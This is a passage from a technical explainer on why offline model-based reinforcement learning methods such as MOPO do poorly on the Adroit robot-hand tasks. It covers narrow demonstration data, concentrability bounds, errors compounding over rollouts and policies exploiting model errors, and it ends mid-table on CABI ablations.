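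Human variation without added noise is less helpful because fingers tend to move together. If the index and middle fingers always bend by the same amount, a model can't learn from the recordings what happens when only one of them bends. Each of the 24 to 30 action dimensions in the hand tasks needs some independent variation.

Some variation is even misleading, because people react to things that the recorded state leaves out. For example, a demonstrator may squeeze harder on feeling an object start to slip, but the slip doesn't appear in the record until one step later. Hard squeezes then tend to come just before recorded slips, and a model trained on the record may predict that squeezing causes slips.

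The pen task also has little data per dimension. It has 69 inputs, 45 for the state and 24 for the action, and 5,000 transitions, or about 72 per input. Hopper's medium dataset has about 71,000 transitions for each of its 14 inputs. Contact makes the inputs interact, and a model with only pairwise products of inputs would already have 2,415 terms for the pen, with about two transitions for each. Those transitions come from 25 demonstrations in which each state closely resembles the one before, so they carry less information than 5,000 independent samples.

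### Coverage and concentrability

Learning theory has a measure for how far a dataset supports a given policy. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, define a model-based concentrability coefficient. It measures how much worse a model can be on the states and actions that a policy visits than on the recorded ones:

$$C(\pi) = \sup_{P' \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \rho}\left[\mathrm{TV}(P'(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s,a))^2\right]}$$

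Here $P$ is the true dynamics, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of candidate models, $\rho$ is the distribution of recorded state-action pairs, and $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of pairs that policy $\pi$ visits in the real environment. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The supremum is the worst ratio over all candidate models.

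In the scalar example, the coefficient is infinite because the model (0.69, -0.28) is exactly right on every recorded pair, which makes the denominator zero, but wrong for the policy $a = -s$, which makes the numerator positive. Ni and colleagues state more generally that if the data leave out any state-action pair that the policy reaches, some model can agree with the truth on all the data and differ from it at that pair.

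Noise makes the coefficient finite. For models that are linear in known features, Uehara and Sun replace the ratio of errors with a relative condition number. It compares, in the least favourable direction of feature space, how strongly the policy and the data vary in that direction, and it is finite if the data cover the subspace that the policy visits. In the scalar example, with states of typical size 1 under both policies, it comes to

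$$1 + \frac{(K' - K)^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \frac{0.36}{\sigma^2}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ this is 37, and with $\sigma = 0.01$ it is about 3,600.

Uehara and Sun prove what the coefficient costs. Their algorithm keeps every candidate model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy whose value is highest in the least favourable of those models. If $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true dynamics, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the chosen policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies, for every comparison policy $\pi$,

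$$V^{\pi} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \leq \frac{c_1}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \ln(c_2 |\mathcal{M}| / \delta)}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted return in the real environment, $n$ is the number of transitions, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. A policy with a coefficient of 37 needs 37 times as much data for the same guarantee as one with a coefficient of 1. The bound is far too loose to use as a forecast. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 10,000, while the largest possible return in their setting is 100, so 5,000 transitions guarantee nothing even for a well-covered policy.

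The form of the bound still matters for Adroit because the comparison policy can be the demonstrator. The demonstrator visits exactly what the data contain, so $C = 1$ regardless of how the candidate models behave elsewhere. With enough data, a method that really optimised against the worst plausible model would do about as well as the demonstrator, even on narrow data. Poor coverage explains why such a method might not do better than the demonstrator, but it doesn't by itself explain MOPO's score of -0.6 on pen-expert, where behaviour cloning scores 85.1. To do that badly, a method also has to let the policy leave the region where the model is reliable without penalising it enough.

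The coefficient also depends on what the candidate models can represent. Uehara and Sun show that it never exceeds the density ratio, the largest value of $d^{\pi}(s,a)/\rho(s,a)$. With continuous actions, this ratio can easily be enormous or infinite, because a new policy favors actions that are rare or absent in the data. The coefficient can still be small for linear models, because an effect measured at one action carries over to every other action. Neural networks are not restricted in this way, and how well they extrapolate is an empirical question.

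Ni and colleagues propose a weaker requirement. They average the numerator and the denominator over a probability distribution of plausible models, whereas Uehara and Sun take the worst case. A bad model that fits the data exactly then no longer makes the coefficient infinite, as long as another plausible model is slightly wrong on the data. This is a theoretical gain, but a finite coefficient can still be huge. If the plausible models all fit the demonstrations closely, the averaged denominator is close to zero and the ratio is large. This would happen with small, narrow datasets that a big network can fit almost perfectly.

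### Contact and rare rewards

Low coverage is more serious because the dynamics of a hand are not smooth. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) lists narrow data, sparse rewards and high-dimensional control among the features that make Adroit much harder than the locomotion tasks. Contact also makes Adroit harder than those tasks.

A fingertip closing on a ball may stop a millimetre short and leave the ball where it is, or go a millimetre further and move it. A network trained on a few examples of each outcome will locate the boundary between them only roughly. Near that boundary, a model with a Gaussian output tends to predict the average of the two outcomes, in which the ball moves half as far. The next prediction in a rollout then starts from a state that never occurs in reality.

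Successful demonstrations also leave out most failures. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept only successful attempts, so the human sets should contain few dropped hammers. The hammer stays in the hand in almost every transition after the grasp, and a model trained on this data may predict that it stays there even when the fingers open. An actor trained in a model with this error gains nothing by holding on tightly.

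Lyu and colleagues built RiskWorld, a toy world with a similar gap. A point moves around a square, and the episode ends with a reward of -3 if the point enters a disc in the centre. They recorded 10,000 steps of a random policy. The recordings contain no transitions inside the disc because entering it ends the episode. A forward model trained on them still generated many transitions inside the disc in three-step rollouts. A model running backwards in time did the same and also produced many states outside the square. Because the random policy took varied actions, the gap in the states alone was enough to cause the error.

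Hand dynamics can be learned despite contact. *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019) trained ensembles of neural networks, used them to plan a robot hand's actions online, and outperformed strong model-free baselines on complex manipulation tasks. The hand collected its own training data, which came to cover the actions the planner chose, including those that failed. The system also replanned at each step from the state the hand had reached, which an actor trained wholly offline can't do during training. The result makes narrow data a more likely cause of offline failure than the hand's dynamics, though the comparison is less clear because the methods also differ.

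Rewards are also hard to model, because the bonuses start at thresholds that the demonstrations seldom cross. In a set of 25 demonstrations, each one crosses a given threshold perhaps once or a few times. The model then has to learn where the bonus begins from a few dozen transitions, all on routes that the demonstrator favoured.

The reward model has the same ambiguity as the scalar example. If the wrist is always in the same position when the nail goes in, the data can't separate a bonus for the nail from a bonus for the wrist. A reward network may give credit for both, and an actor could then collect part of the bonus by moving the wrist alone. Uehara and Sun avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the reward function is known. Adroit users could also supply the reward function, since the bonuses are simple rules. Ni and colleagues learn the reward from data and supply only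 the rule that ends an episode.

### Why a low validation error proves little

Researchers normally check a dynamics model on transitions held back from training. Ni and colleagues train 128 networks per dataset, rank them by squared error on 1,000 held-back transitions from the same dataset, and keep the best 100. For the pen demonstrations, 1,000 transitions is a fifth of the data. MOPO uses the same kind of check.

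Validation on held-back transitions catches overfitting, but it can't detect the errors that narrow data cause. The held-back transitions come from the same demonstrator as the training data, so all three wrong models in the scalar example would have zero validation error. Validation error estimates the model's error under the data distribution, which is the denominator in concentrability, while the policy's performance depends on the model's error under the policy's own distribution, the numerator. A random split makes validation even less informative, because a held-back transition usually has close neighbours from the same demonstration in the training set.

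Lu and colleagues measured the numerator more directly on HalfCheetah and Hopper, in two ways. First, they trained a model on one D4RL dataset and tested it on datasets that other policies had recorded with the same body. Second, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked the five whose return the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined states and actions in the true simulator to get the correct next states. They did this to test uncertainty estimates, but both procedures would work for any model on any simulated task.

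Ni and colleagues applied the cross-dataset approach to locomotion in 2026 and found a clear effect of coverage. Without layer normalisation, models trained on the medium and medium-expert sets tended to break down sooner than models trained on medium-replay, even though the medium-replay sets are at most a fifth of the size. Medium-replay contains the varied experience of a policy that was still learning. Because the experiment replays long action sequences, its results reflect both poor coverage and the growth of errors over many steps.

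The broadest evidence that expert data harm a model comes from Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. They trained DreamerV3, a model-based agent, on 31 simulated tasks, including locomotion, robot manipulation and simple arcade games. One agent learned online. Another, with a different random initialisation, trained on the first agent's complete recordings without acting itself. On many tasks the offline agent scored lower, and its model's error was much larger on the trajectories it produced when tested. In a small maze, the offline agent went to places that its data hardly covered. The median location on its path appeared 54.5 times in the recordings, compared with 650 for the online agent.

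When Chen and colleagues kept only the second half of the recordings, made after the online agent had become competent, the offline agent's model error rose further and its scores fell. Adding more varied data helped. An offline agent that could collect 10% of its data itself generally matched the online agent. A version that collected data only when the model's error on new trajectories exceeded 1.35 times its error on recorded ones needed to collect 5.67% of its data on average. Among the four tasks with individually reported percentages, a pick-and-place manipulation task needed the most, at 9.8%.

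These results support the idea that a model learns poorly from narrow expert data, and 25 demonstrations are far narrower than half of an agent's training history. But when Chen and colleagues gave offline agents the online agent's own model, scores still dropped substantially on some tasks, so model error was only part of the problem. They also warn that a large model error doesn't always lower the score, since a task may not require exact predictions.

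There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for Adroit, though Lyu and colleagues showed that forward models are inaccurate in RiskWorld. The measurement would be easy to make. One could train a model on the pen demonstrations and test it on the cloned and expert pen sets without running the simulator. One could also perturb the demonstrated actions in the simulator and compare the outcomes with the model's predictions.

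Until somebody does this, the evidence for Adroit is indirect. MOBILE and NEUBAY do far better on pen-cloned than on pen-human, and so does MOPO in the scores that Ni and colleagues collect, rising from 10.7 to 54.6. These three methods improve even though the behaviour in the cloned data is worse, with trajectories that average 68.7 against 88.7 for the demonstrations. But two other model-based methods, ARMOR and ROMI, do worse on pen-cloned, with ROMI falling from 63.8 to 57.7. The model-free methods IQL and ReBRAC barely change. IQL scores 78.5 on pen-human and 83.4 on pen-cloned, and ReBRAC, which restrains both the actor and the critic, scores 103.2 and 102.8.

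Poor coverage in the human set would explain the three gains, but so would its small size, since the cloned set is a hundred times larger. Training on a random 5,000 transitions from the cloned set would help separate the two explanations.

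## How one-step errors grow over a rollout

A synthetic rollout feeds each predicted state back into the dynamics model, so an error at one step changes the input to the next. When the data are narrow, one-step errors are large away from the demonstrations. How much they grow over a rollout depends on the physics of the task, the policy, and how the model behaves outside its data.

### A bound on the growth

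Let $f$ be the true dynamics and $\hat{f}$ the learned model, both deterministic for simplicity. A real rollout and a synthetic one start in the same state and apply the same actions, and $e_t = \lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t \rVert$ is the distance between them after $t$ steps. Suppose that the model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state and action in the synthetic rollout. Suppose also that the true dynamics are Lipschitz with constant $L$, which means that two states a distance $d$ apart lead, under the same action, to states at most $Ld$ apart. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)$ splits the next error into two parts:

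$$\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} = \underbrace{\hat{f}(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)}_{\text{new error, at most } \varepsilon} + \underbrace{f(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t)}_{\text{old error passed on, at most } L e_t}$$

So $e_{t+1} \leq L e_t + \varepsilon$. Starting from $e_0 = 0$, the bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. After $H$ steps the geometric series sums to

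$$e_H \leq \varepsilon\, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

For $L = 1$, the bound is $H\varepsilon$. For $L < 1$, it never exceeds $\varepsilon / (1 - L)$, however long the rollout. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| $L$ | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 1.87 |

If the state variables typically span a range of about 1, a prediction that is off by 1.87 is useless, but one that is off by 0.05 may be fine.

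$L$ also depends on the policy. When a policy chooses actions from the current state, $L$ is the constant for the combined map $s \mapsto f(s, \pi(s))$. In the earlier scalar example, with true dynamics $s' = s + 0.5a$, errors under a fixed list of actions neither grow nor shrink, so $L = 1$. The demonstrator's corrections, $a = -0.4s$, reduce $L$ to 0.8. The actor that learned $a = 2.5s$ from the wrong-sign model raises it to 2.25, so errors can grow quickly under a new policy even if they shrink under the demonstrator's.

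The bound also needs $\varepsilon$ to hold at the states the synthetic rollout visits. A validation error of 0.01 doesn't guarantee this. Once a rollout has drifted a little, the next prediction starts from a state less like the training data, and its one-step error may be larger than 0.01.

If we instead split the error by adding and subtracting $\hat{f}(s_t, a_t)$, the recursion becomes $e_{t+1} \leq \hat{L} e_t + \varepsilon$, where $\hat{L}$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model and $\varepsilon$ needs to bound the model's one-step error only at the real states. If the rollout replays a demonstration, those states are in the data and $\varepsilon$ is small. But narrow data contain little information about how the model should respond to a state slightly off the demonstrated path, so they barely constrain $\hat{L}$. In the scalar example, the model $\hat{s}' = 1.2s + 1.0a$ fits the demonstrations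 perfectly. With the actions fixed, it multiplies a small difference between two starting states by 1.2 at every step, or by about 38 over 20 steps, while the true system leaves the difference unchanged.

On a robot hand, $L$ varies from step to step. Near a contact boundary, a tiny error in a fingertip's position can put the ball centimetres from where it should be a few steps later. If one such step multiplies the error by 20, an error of 0.05 becomes 1. Contact can also shrink errors, since a finger closing on a heavy object stops at its surface from many different starting positions. Errors on the hand tasks should therefore grow unevenly, mostly when contact begins or ends.

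### What model error does to the return

The simulation lemma bounds the effect of model error on the return. It compares the return of a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $m$ with its return in the learned model $\hat{m}$. Ni and colleagues prove a general version that covers errors in both rewards and transitions, for rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$:

$$\left| J(\pi, m) - J(\pi, \hat{m}) \right| \leq \frac{2 r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^{\pi}_{\hat{m}}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(m(s,a), \hat{m}(s,a))\right]$$

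Here $d^{\pi}_{\hat{m}}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits in the model, so the average is again over the policy's own states, not the recorded ones. Two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appear because an error can occur at any of the roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps that matter, and each error can distort the rewards of roughly as many later steps.

The bound is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front is 20,000, so an average error of 0.01 permits a gap of 200. This is the largest gap possible, since returns lie between -100 and 100. If the error is at most 0.01 at every state, the real and synthetic rollouts can be coupled so that they agree with probability at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. Only rollouts that have diverged contribute to the gap, which gives a tighter bound of about 100, still half the largest possible gap.

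The lemma is even weaker for simulated robots, because the simulator is deterministic while a typical dynamics model outputs a Gaussian distribution. The total variation distance between a single point and a Gaussian is 1, however close the Gaussian's mean is to the point. Lu and colleagues therefore judge models by squared error, using an argument from Yu and colleagues that replaces total variation with ordinary distance. If the value function changes by at most $c$ per unit of distance and the reward is known, the return gap is at most $\gamma c / (1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between predicted and true next states. With $c = 1$ and an average distance of 0.01, this bound is about 1 instead of 200. On Adroit, though, $c$ is probably large, because the hand loses the bonuses if its grip slips.

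### Branched rollouts

MBPO's branched rollouts, which are short and start from recorded states, are the standard way to limit this growth. Janner and colleagues point out that model errors had often led earlier researchers to test on shortened versions of the benchmark tasks. With branching, a 1,000-step task needs only 5-step predictions, and at $L = 1.2$ the table's bound stays at 0.07. The drawback is that the method relies on the critic's estimate of all rewards after the last predicted step.

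Janner and colleagues' second bound on branched rollouts, which uses the model's error under the current policy, gives a simple rule for how long to make them. After some algebra, the amount that it subtracts from the return in $k$-step rollouts is

$$2 r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\, \varepsilon_{m'}}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ measures how far the current policy is from the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the left term, which is the cost of starting from the old policy's states, and increase the right one. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ steps pays off exactly when $\gamma^k \varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a model error half the size of the policy's shift justifies 69 steps, and one nine-tenths of its size justifies 11. If the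 model error is as large as the shift, the best length is zero.

The model error also depends on the policy shift $\varepsilon_\pi$. Janner and colleagues approximate this dependence as linear, $\varepsilon_{m'} \approx \varepsilon_m + c'\varepsilon_\pi$, where $\varepsilon_m$ is the error on the recorded distribution and $c'$ is a slope that they estimate from experiments. Under this approximation, no rollout helps unless $c'$ is below 1. The slope was steeper for models trained on less data, so rollouts look unpromising with only 25 demonstrations.

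In practice, researchers tune the rollout length. Ni and colleagues put the usual range at 1 to 20 steps, and at 1 to 5 for MOPO. Others let the length vary. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* proves an improvement guarantee that holds only on a set of states where the model is accurate, and its online method, MACURA, ends each rollout when it leaves that set. MACURA still caps rollouts at 10 steps, according to Ni and colleagues.

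MOPO scored low on the robot hand in tests by Lu and colleagues, even with rollout horizons of only 1 or 5 steps. At a horizon of 1, the model never receives its own predictions as input, so growth of state error within rollouts can't be the main reason for those scores. One-step errors can still accumulate through the critic even when rollouts are short, because its value for one state depends on its value for a predicted next state, which may in turn depend on another prediction.

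### What experiments have measured

The recursion gives only an upper limit on the error. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured the actual growth in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*. Their main test system was linear, with three state variables, one action and a little random noise. They could set its eigenvalues, which determine whether disturbances die out (below 1) or grow (above 1). They trained neural networks on 100 trajectories with random actions, then tested them on another 100 by feeding each prediction back in as the next input and comparing the predicted states with the true ones.

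For clearly stable systems, the error soon settled at a constant level, as the recursion predicts for $L < 1$. As the eigenvalues approached 1, predictions got worse quickly, and above 1 they diverged so fast that computing the error became impractical. Errors also differed greatly among three simulated robots (a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor and a reaching arm). Lambert and colleagues concluded that the system's own dynamics were the strongest influence on the size and shape of the errors, ahead of choices about the network and its training.

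In Lambert and colleagues' linear system, the effect of the action changed at random from one trajectory to the next, so no model could learn it. When they set all actions to zero, the prediction error fell by a factor of about 100. A model also can't learn the effect of the action from a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, and that unknown effect would enter every step of a rollout if the actor departed from the demonstrations. This is only an analogy, because Lambert and colleagues used random actions, and their largest system had 15 state dimensions and 5 action dimensions, compared with 45 and 24 for the pen task.

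Lu and colleagues replayed rollouts from model-exploiting policies in the simulator and tracked the error at each step. Across 30,000 rollouts per dataset on Hopper and HalfCheetah, the median error rose with the number of steps on nearly every dataset. But in individual Hopper rollouts, the error stayed low for a while, jumped, and often came down again. Lu and colleagues concluded that errors become more likely as a rollout continues but do not necessarily accumulate.

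They measured the new error at each step, $\varepsilon$ in the recursion, not the accumulated distance $e_t$. A rollout therefore recovers when the model again predicts correctly from its current state, even though the imagined trajectory may still be far from the real one. This distance matters less for training a critic than it seems, because the critic learns from single transitions, and an accurate transition is useful even when it follows a bad one. The exception is an error spike that puts the rollout in a physically impossible state, such as a finger inside the ball, where no next state would be correct.

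Lu and colleagues also found that the model could be wrong close to the recorded data and right far from it. When a rollout was far from the data, a spike in the model's error had usually come first, which suggests that a bad prediction often moves the rollout into states unlike those in the data.

Their search over settings is consistent with this. On six of the twelve locomotion datasets, it selected horizons of 37 to 47 steps, along with penalties on uncertain transitions. Using one setting everywhere, with a horizon of 20, they averaged 49.0 on locomotion, compared with 34.2 for MOPO with a horizon of 1 or 5. They also used a different penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

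### Models that slow the growth

Ni and colleagues use layer normalisation to keep long rollouts from exploding. Their model predicts the change in state from a vector of $k$ hidden features $\psi(s,a)$:

$$\hat{s}' = s + W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{LN}(\psi(s,a)))$$

LN shifts and rescales the features to have mean 0 and variance 1, so their squares sum to $k$ and the vector has length $\sqrt{k}$. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, which can only shorten the vector. One step can therefore move the predicted state by at most $\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$, and $H$ steps by at most

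$$\lVert \hat{s}_H - s_0 \rVert \leq H \sqrt{k}\, \lVert W \rVert$$

Without normalisation, the features can grow with the state, so a large predicted state may cause an even larger change at the next step, and the growth is exponential. With normalisation, the prediction can drift at most linearly over the rollout, even at states unlike any in the data. This is useful when the data are narrow, because they don't constrain the model at those states. But the bound doesn't make the predictions accurate, since a model that always predicted no change would also satisfy it.

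Ni and colleagues trained models on six locomotion datasets and tested each on action sequences from three datasets, which could include its own training data, for 18 combinations. Without layer normalisation, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 combinations and the median error in 12. With layer normalisation, neither exploded in any combination. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the unnormalised model's predictions began to diverge after about 10 steps. Models trained on random behaviour stayed stable under random actions but exploded under the actions of better policies. At least for rollouts of hundreds of steps, these results qualify Lambert and colleagues' conclusion that training choices matter less than the system.

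Any-step models take a starting state and a whole sequence of actions, and directly predict the state at the end of the sequence. Ni and colleagues' ADMPO does this with a recurrent network and uses rollouts of up to 50 steps. In the recursion, an any-step model replaces many small steps with a few large jumps. For example, 20 steps at $L = 1.2$ become four jumps of five steps each. If each jump has an error of 0.074, the five-step bound from the table, the total error is again 1.87. If the model learns the jumps with an error of only 0.02, the total falls to 0.50.

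Predicting several steps in one jump requires a larger input. For the pen task, a five-step jump has 165 inputs instead of 69, and a set of 25 demonstrations contains even fewer alternative action sequences than alternative single actions. Jumping should therefore help most when the data already cover varied behaviour. In the scores that Ni and colleagues collect, ADMPO averages 81.0 on D4RL locomotion, barely above the 80.0 of MOBILE, which uses one-step models. Its successor, ADM-v2, rolls out complete episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well with an uncertainty penalty, but very long rollouts can make it worse when the penalty is light.

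A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in stages. The Diffusion World Model of Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses this process to generate a sequence of future states all at once, instead of feeding each prediction back into the model. An error at step 3 is therefore not an input to step 4. The sequence can still be wrong as a whole, particularly for behaviour that the training data lack. Ding compares the approach with one-step models and combines it with three offline learners, including TD3+BC and IQL.

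The Adroit comparison by Ni and colleagues has scores for only one of these designs, layer normalisation, as part of NEUBAY. They also varied the rollout horizon on the hand data. Their adaptive version ends a rollout when the ensemble's predictions differ more than they do anywhere on the recorded data, and some rollouts last a full episode.

| Dataset | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps | Adaptive |
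|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human | 0.2 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 20.8 |
| Pen, cloned | 6.7 | 52.1 | 86.2 | 91.3 |
| Hammer, cloned | 0.2 | 1.1 | 17.8 | 14.4 |

On the cloned datasets, longer rollouts did far better, so their benefits outweighed any error they accumulated. NEUBAY is unusual in relying on long rollouts to keep the critic's estimates in check, which is also why its 3-step scores are so low. On the human pen data, it did badly at every rollout length. The standard deviation of the adaptive score there is 13.2, too large for the order of the other three scores to mean much.

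## What changes when the policy in training chooses the synthetic actions

MOPO did badly on the Adroit robot hand even with one-step rollouts. These rollouts start from recorded states, so the action is the only model input that can depart from the data. In MOPO and most related methods, the actor picks that action, and its choice changes slightly after each update. Lyu and colleagues gave this as the second half of their explanation for the Adroit scores.

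### One turn of the loop

Consider one recorded state from the pen demonstrations, with the actor still close to the demonstrator.

1. The critic assigns a value to every action in that state. The data support only the values near the demonstrated action, and the critic overrates some of the others.
2. The next update shifts the actor towards an overrated action.
3. In the next batch of rollouts, the actor takes that action. The dynamics model has no recorded example of it, so the predicted next state and reward are extrapolations.
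4. If the predicted outcome is poor, the critic lowers its value and the actor turns back. If the predicted outcome is good, the critic trains on it, and the inflated value now agrees with the synthetic data.
5. The actor moves further in the same direction, where the model is even less reliable.

The model may underestimate actions as often as it overestimates them. The actor avoids an action that looks worse than it is, and so misses an opportunity, but it is drawn to an action that looks better than it is, and later rollouts repeat the error, which is called model exploitation. Mixing recorded transitions into each batch doesn't prevent this, because they correct the critic only at recorded actions, while the Bellman target uses the critic's value for the action the actor would take next.

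The loop can start from a model that fits the data perfectly. In the one-variable example from earlier, the true dynamics are $s' = s + 0.5a$, the demonstrator plays $a = -0.4s$, and the task is to bring $s$ to zero. The exact fit with the smallest weights is $\hat{s}' = 0.69s - 0.28a$. An actor that improves step by step in this model goes through policies like these:

| Policy | Next state in the model | Next state in reality |
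|---|---|---|
| $a = -0.4s$ (demonstrator) | $0.80s$ | $0.80s$ |
| $a = 0$ | $0.69s$ | $1.00s$ |
| $a = s$ | $0.41s$ | $1.50s$ |
| $a = 2.5s$ | about $0$ | $2.25s$ |

Each change looks like progress in the model and makes the real policy worse.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, show the same effect with neural networks. Their example has a one-dimensional state and action, and the reward equals the state. Actions range from -1 to 1, but the dataset covers only -0.3 to 0.3, and the best recorded action is 0.3. An ensemble fitted to this data predicted, by extrapolation, that an action near 1 would lead to the best state. After 15 iterations of SAC in the model, the critic's values were far too high and the actor had settled near 1.

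### Why optimisation finds the favourable errors

Suppose ten candidate policies all have a true return of 0, and the model's estimates of their returns have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates is 1.54 on average. With 1,000 candidates, the highest is 3.24 on average. Even a model that is right on average therefore overestimates the policy that looks best, and the overestimate grows with the number of candidates.

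More action dimensions mean more alternatives. Suppose the true value is flat around the demonstrated action $a_0$, and the model's error in the value is linear, $e \cdot (a - a_0)$, where $e$ has $m$ independent entries with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the actor moves a distance $\rho$ in a direction chosen without regard to the model, the typical error is $\rho\sigma$. Gradient ascent instead moves in the direction of $e$, and the error becomes

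$$\rho \lVert e \rVert \approx \rho\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

The factor $\sqrt{m}$ is about 1.7 for Hopper, 4.9 for the pen task and 5.5 for relocate. With the same model accuracy per dimension and the same distance from the data, exploitation is about three times as large on the hand tasks as on Hopper. Accuracy probably also varies with direction. If the demonstrator always bent two fingers together, the model's error is largest for moving them apart, and if that error is positive, gradient ascent will push the policy toward that movement.

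### How online agents correct the errors

An online agent soon tries an action that the model overestimates, and the model learns the true outcome. Data collection therefore concentrates where the model predicts high reward, which is where an overestimate would do the most harm.

Chen and colleagues tested how much this correction matters. Their agent, DreamerV3, trains its actor and critic entirely on rollouts in the learned model, and the actor chooses every action in them. They trained an offline agent that had the online agent's complete recordings from the start, and a "tandem" agent that received the same training batches as the online agent, in the same order, and differed from it only in its initial network weights. They gave every agent a budget of 1 million environment steps per task and averaged results over three seeds.

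The tandem agents generally scored below the online agents. In the maze, the median location on the tandem agent's path appeared 37 times in the recordings, even fewer than for the other offline agent. So data that correct one actor's mistakes don't necessarily correct another's. In a single-seed test, Chen and colleagues initialized tandem agents with a weighted average of the online agent's initial weights and new random weights. Even a small contribution from the new weights eventually caused a large difference in score.

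A second experiment comes closer to isolating the actor's effect. Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the online agent's model at every training step, so that only the actor and critic differed. This recovered nearly all of the lost performance on a hopping task, but a large gap remained on a four-legged running task. Giving the other offline agent a frozen copy of the online agent's final model brought no comparable benefit. A model that suits the policy that collected its data can therefore still mislead a different policy, although some of the gap may come from ordinary instability in actor-critic training.

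The critics' value estimates fit the exploitation account. Chen and colleagues compared the critic's value at the start of a test trajectory with the discounted reward the agent then collected. The offline critics gave high values to trajectories that earned little, and their error stayed well above the online critic's throughout training. The measure is noisy, since even the online critic's error exceeded the true return on the pick-and-place task. On the running task, one offline agent overestimated its value without much loss in score.

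In the maze, the offline agent first went wrong in places that the data covered well. It moved in an unusual direction while the model's error was still low, and only then reached unfamiliar states, where the error rose and the agent's actions got worse. Training had therefore already damaged the actor. A policy on the robot hand could likewise drop the pen from a starting pose that every demonstration covers.

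A small amount of the agent's own experience repaired most of this, but the amount needed varied by task. With an adaptive schedule, two of the 31 tasks needed no new data and one reaching task needed 20.3%. A fixed share of 1% made training fluctuate strongly on some tasks and sometimes gave worse results than no new data. Chen and colleagues suggest that so little new data disturbs the model's training without correcting much.

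These agents had no uncertainty penalty and no term tying the actor to recorded actions, and none of the tasks used the Adroit hand. MOPO's penalty is meant to restrain the loop, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MOPO.

### Detecting exploitation

Replaying imagined rollouts in the true simulator, as Lu and colleagues did, can also detect exploitation. They trained policies for 500 iterations from four random seeds, without a penalty, and called a policy "exploitative" if the model greatly overestimated its return. Comparing predicted and real returns shows whether a policy exploits the model, and the replay shows which transitions the model gets wrong. The simulator accepted almost any imagined state, although they had to clip extreme values to between -10 and 10.

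Lu and colleagues plotted 10,000 transitions from exploitative rollouts alongside 10,000 recorded ones from Hopper's medium-replay data. Some of the imagined transitions overlapped with the data, and others lay where the data were sparse. They were about as varied as the recorded ones, so the policies had not all converged on one flaw in the model. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, the model's error didn't grow over the rollout as it did elsewhere, and Lu and colleagues suspect that their policies had failed to exploit that model.

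Lu and colleagues ran the protocol only on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Adroit, comparing returns alone, in the model and in reality, would be a useful test of the actor's role. If MOPO's actor on pen-expert had a high return in the model and a score near zero in reality, exploitation would be a good explanation. If its return were low in the model too, the cause would have to be something else, such as a penalty that outweighs the reward or a critic that never learned the task. The replay would be harder on the pen task because the simulator needs the finger velocities, which the recorded state leaves out. For the walking robots, the one missing value was a displacement, and they found that setting it to 0 didn't affect the dynamics.

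### Taking the choice away from the actor

Ablations by Lyu and colleagues come closest to testing the actor's role on Adroit. Their method, confidence-aware bidirectional offline model-based imagination (CABI), generates all synthetic data before policy training begins, so the actor can't influence it.

Two conditional variational autoencoders generate the actions, one for rollouts that run forwards from a recorded state and the other for rollouts that run backwards from one. Each learns to compress a recorded action into a short code, given the state, and to rebuild the action from the code. Decoding random codes then produces varied actions that resemble the recorded ones.

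CABI checks a forward step from $s$ to the predicted state $\hat{s}'$ by using the backward model to reconstruct the earlier state $\tilde{s}$ from $\hat{s}'$. If $\tilde{s}$ is far from $s$, at least one of the models is wrong. CABI sorts each batch by this distance and keeps the closest 20%. It checks backward steps the same way, using the forward model for the reconstruction. Lyu and colleagues prefer a fixed share to a fixed distance because a distance threshold would need tuning for each dataset.

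The ablations train BCQ on data from different parts of this procedure.

| Datasets | BCQ alone | Forward model added | Backward model added | Both added | Both, with agreement check |
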